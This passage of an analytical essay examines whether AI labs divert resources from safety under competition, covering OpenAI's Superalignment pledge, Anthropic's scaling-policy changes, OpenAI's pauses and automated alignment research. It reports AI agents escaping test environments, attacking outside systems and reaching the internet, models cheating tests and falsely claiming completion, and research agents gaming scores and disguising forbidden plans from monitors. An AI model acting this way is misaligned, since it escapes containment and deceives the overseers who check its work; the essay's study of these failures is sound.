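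Staff can push back, and a lab that depends on scarce researchers has to take them seriously. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that the risk was serious and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. But when a safety researcher resigns, the lab loses safety capacity, and the threat of resignation weakens as AI does more of the research and the lab needs its human staff less.

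### Lead, danger and trust

A lab with a large lead can be careful and still stay ahead. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast, so it could spend a good deal on safety without the Chinese lab overtaking it. It could spend much less before another American lab overtook it, if Cotra is right that only about a month separates the American labs.

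Some experimental evidence suggests that people cut corners when they fall behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired volunteers in a game where an unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 but raised their own risk of a setback. Players chose unsafe moves more often when they were behind, and more often after their opponent had chosen one. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. The result about falling behind is weak evidence because it came from exploratory analysis after the planned hypotheses had failed, and it only just reached statistical significance. The game also had no catastrophe that would affect both players.

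Theorists disagree about whether fear of a shared disaster would slow a race. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a disaster that would hit both racers equally does not affect each one's choice between moving now and waiting, so even warning shots fail to stop them. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result for two firms that can adjust their speed at any time. The danger in their game depends on how far the most capable model has run ahead of safety research. The firms race when the danger is low and may either race or show restraint when it is moderate. When it is high, restraint is an equilibrium but racing is not.

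The disagreement is about whether a firm makes itself safer by holding back. Holding back helps little if the rival will continue anyway, but it does help if the rival would also rather stop. Fudenberg and Koh also take the speed of safety research as given, so their result is about how fast firms move and does not show that firms would fund safety.

Firms also have to recognise the danger before they will hold back because of it, and some of their leaders now do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer", Axios reported.

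Where both racing and restraint are possible, the outcome depends on whether the labs trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if a firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a time, because the firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues instead find that information raises the risk, but the teams in their model choose only once, so a leader learns only how much caution it must give up to win. Labs that can respond to each other can also use information to catch a rival that breaks its word.

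Real labs can respond to each other, so visibility should help them, but a growing internal gap would remove that visibility. A lab would also need to see how its rivals divide their compute, because a rival could keep its public promises and quietly move chips out of safety. If the leaders are only a month or so apart, a lab that cannot check has good reason to assume that its rivals are moving chips this way.

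## What have labs done so far when safety and speed competed?

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team, called Superalignment, that would work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI agent that proposes, runs and assesses alignment experiments with little human help, and then run it on vast amounts of compute. OpenAI said it would set aside 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" for this work over four years, but it closed the team ten months after the announcement.

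### The 20% pledge

For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to six anonymous sources who knew the team's work, and all of them said it never received anything close to 20%. The team drew on the company's regular compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. After resigning in May 2024, Jan Leike, who had led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled for compute.

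It is less clear that OpenAI broke its promise. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of it left to the end. At 5% a year, OpenAI would have had to provide only about 4% by May 2024, so it could have been on schedule even if the team had received far less than 20%. The refusals are better evidence that safety lost out, because the team had work ready for the chips and managers preferred to use them for something else.

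The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not of what it would buy later. If a lab has secured 100 units of compute, promises 20 of them to safety, and then uses 100, 200, 400 and 800 units over the next four years, the promise comes to 1.3% of the compute it uses in that time.

In a July 2024 letter, US senators asked whether OpenAI still planned to honour the commitment. OpenAI replied that it did, NDTV reported, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the 20% was for safety efforts "across the entire company". The original announcement partly supports this reading, because OpenAI had written that it expected many teams to contribute. But the compute was for aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI had described its safety work on current models such as ChatGPT as additional to that. The promise is much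 easier to keep if work on current models counts towards it. The four years end in July 2027, and OpenAI does not appear to have published any account of how much compute it has used for this so far.

Competition may not have been the main cause of the shortage, either. Five of Kahn's sources said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman, who soon returned. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about compute. A quarrel like his with Altman could leave a safety team short of compute even in a company with no rivals, although such a company would have had less reason to want the chips for products.

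Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that safety work had to rise to match the stakes of each new model. They put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make later ones safe. That choice is defensible, but a race would also encourage it, since testing helps with the next product and the theory may not help for years.

### Closed teams and dismissals

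In early 2026 OpenAI closed another team with "alignment" in its name. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the seven members of Mission Alignment to other teams and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist". OpenAI confirmed the reassignments. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quoted OpenAI's description of the team's purpose as keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". But OpenAI had created the team in 2024 to promote the company's mission, which is closer to communication than to alignment research, so the reassignments are weak evidence that it diverted safety capacity to other work.

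The loss of senior safety staff probably matters more. By August, Achiam had left OpenAI, as had its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and a former leader of its AI safety teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios did not report their reasons, which may have been unrelated to safety.

By early October OpenAI had also fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, also reported that OpenAI denied this,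 saying the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

OpenAI gave no details, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concludes from the case that labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Twenty House Democrats later asked Altman to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Whatever the reason for the dismissals, two of the three had been passing information between OpenAI and people outside it. Rival labs need that kind of contact to trust each other enough to slow down. The researchers feared that the firings had made colleagues less willing to speak freely.

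### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic had made a stronger promise than OpenAI. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, in February 2026, had no such unconditional promise, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Semafor reported an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

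Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in the post that introduced the new version. The danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial might have helped, but such trials take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish. Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped. Finally, some of the safeguards were more than any company could provide alone. For example, the research organisation RAND considered the highest standard of protection against model theft "currently not possible".

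Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The new version kept two promises to delay, both of which depend on rivals. Anthropic would delay if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon match its model, for as long as it believed it had a significant lead. It would also delay to catch up on safety if it had strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained. Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless rival. The promises cover models that could double the pace of AI progress. In October, Anthropic told investors that it might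 soon reach roughly that threshold. It planned outside review and close monitoring of its own development work for such models, but wrote that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about their safety. It had issued three more versions by 26 May.

Two earlier revisions had made the policy easier to meet, though each may have been sensible. In October 2024 Anthropic doubled the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. In May 2025, the month it activated its stricter safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security had to withstand, arguing that the dangers in question did not require that protection.

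The policy also had good effects while the promise was in force. Anthropic says that it developed better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons so that it could comply, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, read the change as basically giving up on hard commitments, but preferred that Anthropic do so openly rather than quietly break them later.

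Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. The episode shows that a lab with an unusually strong reputation for caution expected competition to make the promise too hard to keep, and said so. It does not show that Anthropic spent less on safety. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reports a similar exception at OpenAI, which may adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections.

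### Less time for outside testers

Labs also let outside specialists test models before release, but in July 2026 some of those testers said they were getting days instead of weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* described researchers who shared a single connection to a model and reached its usage cap before they could finish a large evaluation. Labs provide this access voluntarily. A former METR researcher told Axios that testers therefore have to stay on a company's "good side", and blamed this dependence for the short testing windows and limited access.

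Some of the pressure on testers has causes other than release speed. Harder tests need more compute. One evaluation company wanted to test whether models could exploit unpublished software flaws, and found that information about a single flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000. Models also increasingly recognise tests and cheat on them, which would be a problem however long testers had. But the shorter testing windows are a direct result of how fast labs release models, and a lab could lengthen them by releasing later. The shorter windows are probably the clearest current example of safety giving way to speed, though the evidence for them is what unnamed testers told one news outlet.

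The tests may also come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, argued that a capable misaligned model could do harm before release, during training or internal tests. This happened at OpenAI in July.

### OpenAI's two pauses

After its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored code execution in a more limited form, then reviewed the other work case by case. On 7 August it concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in OpenAI's safety rules.

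OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gave both events as reasons for slowing down. For two weeks, the company had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for success) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

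Some of the resources went to safety. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into its new secure environments first, so capability experiments had to wait. It also estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much compute as the model use being monitored. This figure is unrelated to the 20% in the Superalignment pledge. If monitored work takes 30 of a lab's 100 units of compute, monitoring takes another 6, none of which goes to new alignment research. A lab could therefore devote considerably more compute to safety without running any more alignment experiments.

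Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought it was a legitimate effort but told Axios that more researchers would have left without it. The pause did not delay OpenAI's plans for long. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and set out safeguards for its release.

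The second pause followed a smaller failure. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's restrictions and reached the public internet. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped that run and later extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI counts eleven days, but *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) placed the decision to halt development on 25 September or shortly after, so the full halt may have lasted less than a week. The full halt came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer.

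OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again. During the halt, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to document their safety evidence before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By 18 November, OpenAI had cut off frontier training from the live internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. So the second pause, which OpenAI began without waiting for its rivals, led to lasting changes in how the company trains models.

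Anthropic did not join the August pause. Days before OpenAI announced it, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not require one if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to systems during tests, after staff accidentally left them with an internet connection. Outsiders had little way to tell whether Anthropic had better safeguards or was more willing to trust the ones it had.

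### Calls to slow down together

In September, after the Hugging Face incident and a summer of much faster progress, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted labs to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He said this did not mean halting training.

The essay describes three steps. In the first, each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed to this alone. There is a precedent in banking, where regulators place supervisors inside banks. In the second step, labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. They would need government help with the legal obstacles. In the third, governments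 try to reach agreement with authoritarian states.

The step that Anthropic took alone makes it somewhat less secretive but slows it very little. The steps that would limit its speed require other people's agreement. This fits its February policy and is how a lab in a stag hunt would behave.

Other lab leaders were receptive in general terms. Axios reported that all the frontier companies had signed a letter in favour of "pacing" by August, and Condon noted that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. Altman and Brockman later proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A lab would have to prove that safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), they wanted the first check to be on how well people can monitor a model, but left open where the threshold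 would lie and how to pass it. They also said that OpenAI's pause had hurt its competitive position. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

OpenAI slowed down on its own for at least a week or two, after the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested in February that no company could do so without help from regulators.

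### What outsiders can measure

Pledges, departures and pauses are all indirect evidence of diversion. The obvious test is to look at safety's share of a lab's resources.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) is the one attempt to track safety's share of research across labs. It covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, running up to 2025. Finke used Gemini, a Google model, to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, then rounded each estimate to a yes or a no and fitted a curve for each lab. Safety's share rose at OpenAI and slightly at DeepMind. It fell clearly at Anthropic, which Finke called the biggest surprise in the data.

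The surprising result may come from the sample. Commenters on the forum version of the study pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its safety work on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not searched. DeepMind's share looks low partly because it publishes a lot of ordinary science. The method also counts a short post the same as a year's work by a large team. Finke acknowledged that the confidence intervals for the three labs overlap or nearly overlap.

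Secrecy is a more serious problem, because labs rarely publish research that improves their best models. For example, a lab might do 20 safety projects and 80 capability projects in one year and publish them all, so that safety makes up 20% of its papers. If it does 15 safety projects and 85 capability projects the next year, but publishes all of the safety projects and only 15 of the capability projects, safety's share of its papers rises to 50% while its share of the work falls to 15%. A lab under competitive pressure has good reason to hide its capability research, so OpenAI's share of safety papers could have risen even if it diverted effort from safety to capabilities. Finke's study is too weak to show whether such a diversion took place.

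Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only 9.6% going to the final training runs of released models. The shares at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that were never released. Managers can change how they use this compute from month to month, so they could give more of it to safety without cancelling a flagship model.

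Epoch AI, which published those estimates, has also divided up the total spending of three companies:

| Company and period | Total spending | Research and development compute | Running models for users | Staff and everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7 billion | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $314 million | 45% | 12% | 43% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $312 million | 59% | 3% | 38% |

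The Anthropic row depends on press reports of the company's projections, and Epoch calls it somewhat speculative. The figures for the other two companies come from their share-listing filings. None of the three reports safety spending separately from research compute and staff. The data are equally consistent with safety taking 5% of Anthropic's research compute spending in 2025, about $205 million, or 20%, about $820 million.

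OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not appear to publish the share of their compute or staff that works on safety. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks of AI, but he gave no figure. OpenAI's 20% was a target, and its estimate for monitoring covers a single safeguard. Even an honest figure would need a definition of safety, as the argument over the Superalignment pledge shows. A lab that counts product testing and security as safety can report a large share while devoting little to alignment. So nobody outside the labs can say whether safety's share has gone up or down since 2023.

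### How far the past predicts the crunch period

By OpenAI's count, its two pauses total about 25 days, a week longer than the delay from doubling the safety share in Gan's calibration. OpenAI accepted both within a few months while its closest rival carried on, which counts against the idea that a lab in a race will never give up time for safety. The comparison overstates OpenAI's delay, since some of its training continued through the August pause. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, because its agents had attacked other companies and it needed to repair its own containment.

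The Superalignment team was set up to prepare for systems that did not yet exist, not in response to an incident, and no customer would have noticed if it failed. When its requests for chips competed with other uses, it lost, at a time when a month's delay mattered much less to a lab than it would late in the crunch period. Outside testers are in a similar position, because if they miss a danger for lack of time, nobody sees a loss until it causes harm.

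Labs' behavior under ordinary competition is therefore a better guide to which safety work will suffer in the crunch period than to how much they will spend in total. They will probably keep funding containment and monitoring, where failures are visible. Work on hidden misalignment, or on models a generation or two ahead, is more likely to be underfunded, and the plan to automate alignment research depends on both. If the crunch period has already begun, the 2026 episodes deserve more weight than those of 2023 and 2024. They are also more encouraging, but each pause lasted two weeks or less and followed a failure that the lab could see. No lab is yet known to have given up a month because of a danger it had not observed.

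## How far can automated research speed up safety work?

In 2026, Anthropic built a limited version of the automated alignment researcher that OpenAI's Superalignment team had planned. Jan Leike, who had led the OpenAI team, co-authored the paper on the first experiment. Anthropic's agents do well on problems where a computer can score the answer. Much of safety research can't be scored this way, and that work may limit how fast the field as a whole can progress.

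### How an automated alignment researcher works

The fullest account comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Their agents run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and each team tries to fix one fault in a small "target" model. Four agents first survey the published research on the fault. Five others then work in parallel, each repeating the same cycle:

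1. Read the survey, search the web, look at the results so far and rank a few candidate methods.
2. Write up the best candidate as a short paper, including its training data and the reasons for trying it.
3. Submit the code to monitors, which reject it if it breaks the rules or does something the paper leaves out.
4. Train the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a high-end Nvidia chip.
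5. Send the trained model to a separate program for scoring.
6. Post the score and the code to a forum that all five agents read, then start again.

The agents stop after 48 hours, or earlier if their scores level off. Between cycles, they keep only a file of notes on what they have tried.

The rules bar agents from using benchmark questions as training data or having the target model copy a better-behaved model, because an agent could raise its score in these ways without learning anything about alignment. Writing the paper before training also stops an agent from making up a justification after seeing the result.

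Sharing and reading both seem to help. In trial runs on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), removing the forum cut the improvement from 23% to 17% of the maximum possible, and removing the survey cut it from 29% to 21%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences could be due to chance.

### Ten failures and 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues tested the agents on ten failures that other researchers had already studied and built benchmarks for.

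| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request disguised to get past its safeguards |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | Says something under pressure that it privately knows to be false |
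| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

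share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A method that raises a model's score from 60% to 90% closes three-quarters of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a large gain on one benchmark was not enough. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

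In its account of the study, Anthropic reported that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains persisted when Chen and colleagues applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held up under Petri, an open-source tool that stages conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Varied tests were important because agents that worked on only one benchmark found nothing that generalised.

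For comparison, 28 safety researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten failures. They averaged 2.5 years in the field, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On all seven failures, the best agent method beat the best human idea, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a researcher.

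This is weaker evidence of the quality of the agents' ideas than it seems. The researchers submitted a method without ever seeing its score, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and kept the best. When scores are noisy, the best of 150 looks better than it is. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check, so the agents had little to beat. The agents took 8.6 hours on the other four.

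In the most quoted result, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six human researchers closed 20% on average. But Anthropic says the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues see the study as support for a division of labour, not as a direct contest. People would choose the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine what the agents find.

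The agents' methods were also rather conventional. On sycophancy, 98% of them trained the target model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a published technique. Chen and colleagues ran two more agents that had to keep proposing ideas until another model judged one new enough. In the Petri audits, the resulting method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. For now, the agents mainly add a great many careful attempts at known approaches.

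### From small models to real products

An earlier experiment shows why success on a small model may not carry over. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The weak model stands in for people who will have to supervise AI smarter than they are. A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than the weak one, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

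In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. AI agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000. The agents had worked on chat tasks, but their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Another of their methods scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened coding performance.

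Wen and colleagues then tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training infrastructure. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They tested only one idea, and they suspected that their simple set-up was to blame. But they also noticed that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with, which would produce the same result.

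Chen and colleagues got further with a production model. They had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, before it had received most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. With the best set, the model scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. That set had about 2,400 examples, and Anthropic estimates that this made it roughly 15,000 times as efficient as the company's own procedure.

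That last figure should be heavily discounted, because the agent was working directly on the audit that produced the score, and Anthropic's full training has to address many problems that the audit leaves out. Still, this is the more important of the two tests, because the labs' plans rely on each model helping to align a stronger successor. In this test the successor was only slightly stronger, scoring 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index compared with 156 for the earlier model.

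The experiments gave different results on how much direction agents need from people. In the April study, agents that each received a different, vague starting point did far better than agents given none, which soon converged on similar ideas. In the later study, 30 runs that began from a researcher's idea did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own. The later agents had a stronger model and a survey of the literature, and either could have made a researcher's idea unnecessary.

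### What the experiments leave out

Chen and colleagues originally called their study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". The addition matters more, because an agent needs a benchmark to work on, and nobody can build a benchmark for a failure until someone has noticed it. A failure that first appears in next year's models, or that shows up once in a million conversations, has no benchmark yet.

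The study also did not check whether the improvements last. Labs put their models through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could undo an earlier fix. The capability tests covered only three areas, so a method could have damaged abilities that nobody measured.

The agents' success also depended on getting a result about every half-hour. If a failure appeared only after a model had worked on its own for three days, testing 150 methods would take 450 days, or 90 days with five agents testing in parallel. More chips would shorten the total, but each test would still take at least three days. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to keep improving under these conditions, though perhaps more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

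### Work without a score

The strongest doubts about automating the rest of alignment research come from four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which each generation of agents works out how to align the next. The agents and their human colleagues then estimate the probability that the new generation is scheming, meaning that it is pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is low enough, the lab deploys the new agents, which do the same for their successors.

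Bowkis and colleagues call this estimate an overall safety assessment. They argue that it could be disastrously wrong even if every agent is honest and every person is careful.

Nobody can directly measure how safe a powerful model is, because a lab can't safely give it the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does. Labs have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how far the results apply to the powerful model. There are no clear criteria for judging this well, and people's opinions about it are systematically flawed. Deciding which lines of research deserve more resources requires similar judgement. Capability researchers face fewer of these judgements because they can rely more on benchmarks.

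Scientists have long made such mistakes. In the 19th century most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. Physicists had time to correct their mistake, but a lab that wrongly trusts a superintelligent model might not.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make the problem of undetected errors worse. Developers train models partly on human approval, which removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. The work gets better, but the number of errors reviewers find becomes a poor guide to how many remain. AI also makes mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents produce far more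 research than people can read closely, and they may later make arguments that no human can follow.

There is some evidence that current models oversell their work. When developers gave them impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of cases. But Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. Their argument is a good reason for caution about AI-written alignment research, but they do not estimate how often such research would mislead. They also do not measure how many of its errors get past reviewers, or compare that with research by humans.

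### When the evidence shares a flaw

A safety assessment can fail even when every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that a new model is not scheming, but all depend on the same theory of how models behave.

As an invented example, suppose a lab initially thinks there is a 50% chance that its model is scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, ten of them multiply the odds against scheming by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory the papers share is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence and the chance of scheming stays at 50%. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%, which is fifty times as high. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would barely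 change that figure.

Human researchers share assumptions, but copies of one model share nearly everything, including their training data. So a lab that replaces 50 researchers with 50,000 agents may get much more evidence but few additional independent views.

Researchers have two main ideas for getting reliable work on tasks like these. One is to train agents on similar tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over. Wen and colleagues chose to study weak-to-strong supervision partly because a general solution would let people train agents on work they cannot grade well themselves. Bowkis and colleagues argue that nobody can confirm the skill has carried over without some way to grade the harder task. The other idea is to break a hard judgement into easier ones, for instance by having two AIs debate it in front of a human judge. Some of the pieces will still need judgement,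 and existing schemes have no good way to recombine pieces whose errors are related.

Labs have a commercial reason to solve this problem, because a lot of valuable work in other fields is also hard to grade. But the solution could come too late to be much use if AI gets good at capability research first.

### Agents that cheat

Bowkis and colleagues set sabotage aside, but Wen and colleagues found a mild form of dishonesty in their experiments. One agent ignored the weak teacher on mathematics problems and told the student to pick whichever answer came up most often. Another ran the code it was supposed to assess and read off the result. Limiting how often agents could submit answers stopped such tricks only when the limit was around ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

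Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods they reported came from a cheating attempt.

They caught these cases by having another copy of Opus 4.8 read the agents' work, including their written reasoning. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that this caught most of them, because Opus 4.8 still tends to write down what it is doing. Later models may not, and the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that frontier models are already becoming harder to monitor this way.

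Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people will slow the research if they check everything the AI produces, but will give the AI the power to take over if they stop checking. Better control and interpretability would ease this tradeoff by giving people grounds to trust work they have not checked line by line.

### The slow part sets the pace

The cost of checking is easy to underestimate. A simple formula shows how much slow steps like this hold back the whole:

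overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share left at the old speed + share sped up ÷ its speed-up)

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole project can go. If AI does 80% of a 100-week safety project 20 times faster, those 80 weeks shrink to 4 but the other 20 remain, so the project takes 24 weeks and runs about 4.2 times faster. If AI speeds up 95% of the work by the same factor, the project takes 9.75 weeks and runs about 10.3 times faster.

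| Share of work done 20 times faster | Time for a 100-week project | Overall speed-up | Speed-up if that share took no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5 weeks | 1.9 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 24 weeks | 4.2 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 9.75 weeks | 10.3 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 5.95 weeks | 16.8 times | 100 times |

If 95% of capability research speeds up in this way but only 80% of safety research does, then in one year capability researchers get through 10.3 years of work at the old pace and safety researchers get through 4.2. Safety falls behind by a factor of about 2.5, even though the lab has not diverted any resources, including AI labour, away from it. By Cotton-Barratt's formula, the lab would have to raise the ratio of safety spending to capability spending by the same factor for safety to keep up.

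More money might not help much if it all goes on AI labour. In the 80% case, 20 of the remaining 24 weeks are work that AI does not speed up. Making the agents 100 times faster instead of 20 would raise the overall speed-up only from 4.2 to 4.8. Halving the time people need for their part would raise it to 7.1. A lab in this position would gain more from experienced people, or from better ways of checking AI's work, than from more chips.

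These shares are made up, and the true ones could make the gap larger or smaller. The human part may grow because people have to read what the agents write. If it rose from 20 weeks to 30, the overall speed-up would drop to 2.9. The human part could also shrink if researchers change how they work. Anthropic suggests that agents running huge numbers of cheap experiments could make up for a lack of "research taste", the intuition about which ideas are worth trying. Safety research would then need less slow human judgement, although people would still have to make sure that the experiments measured the right thing.

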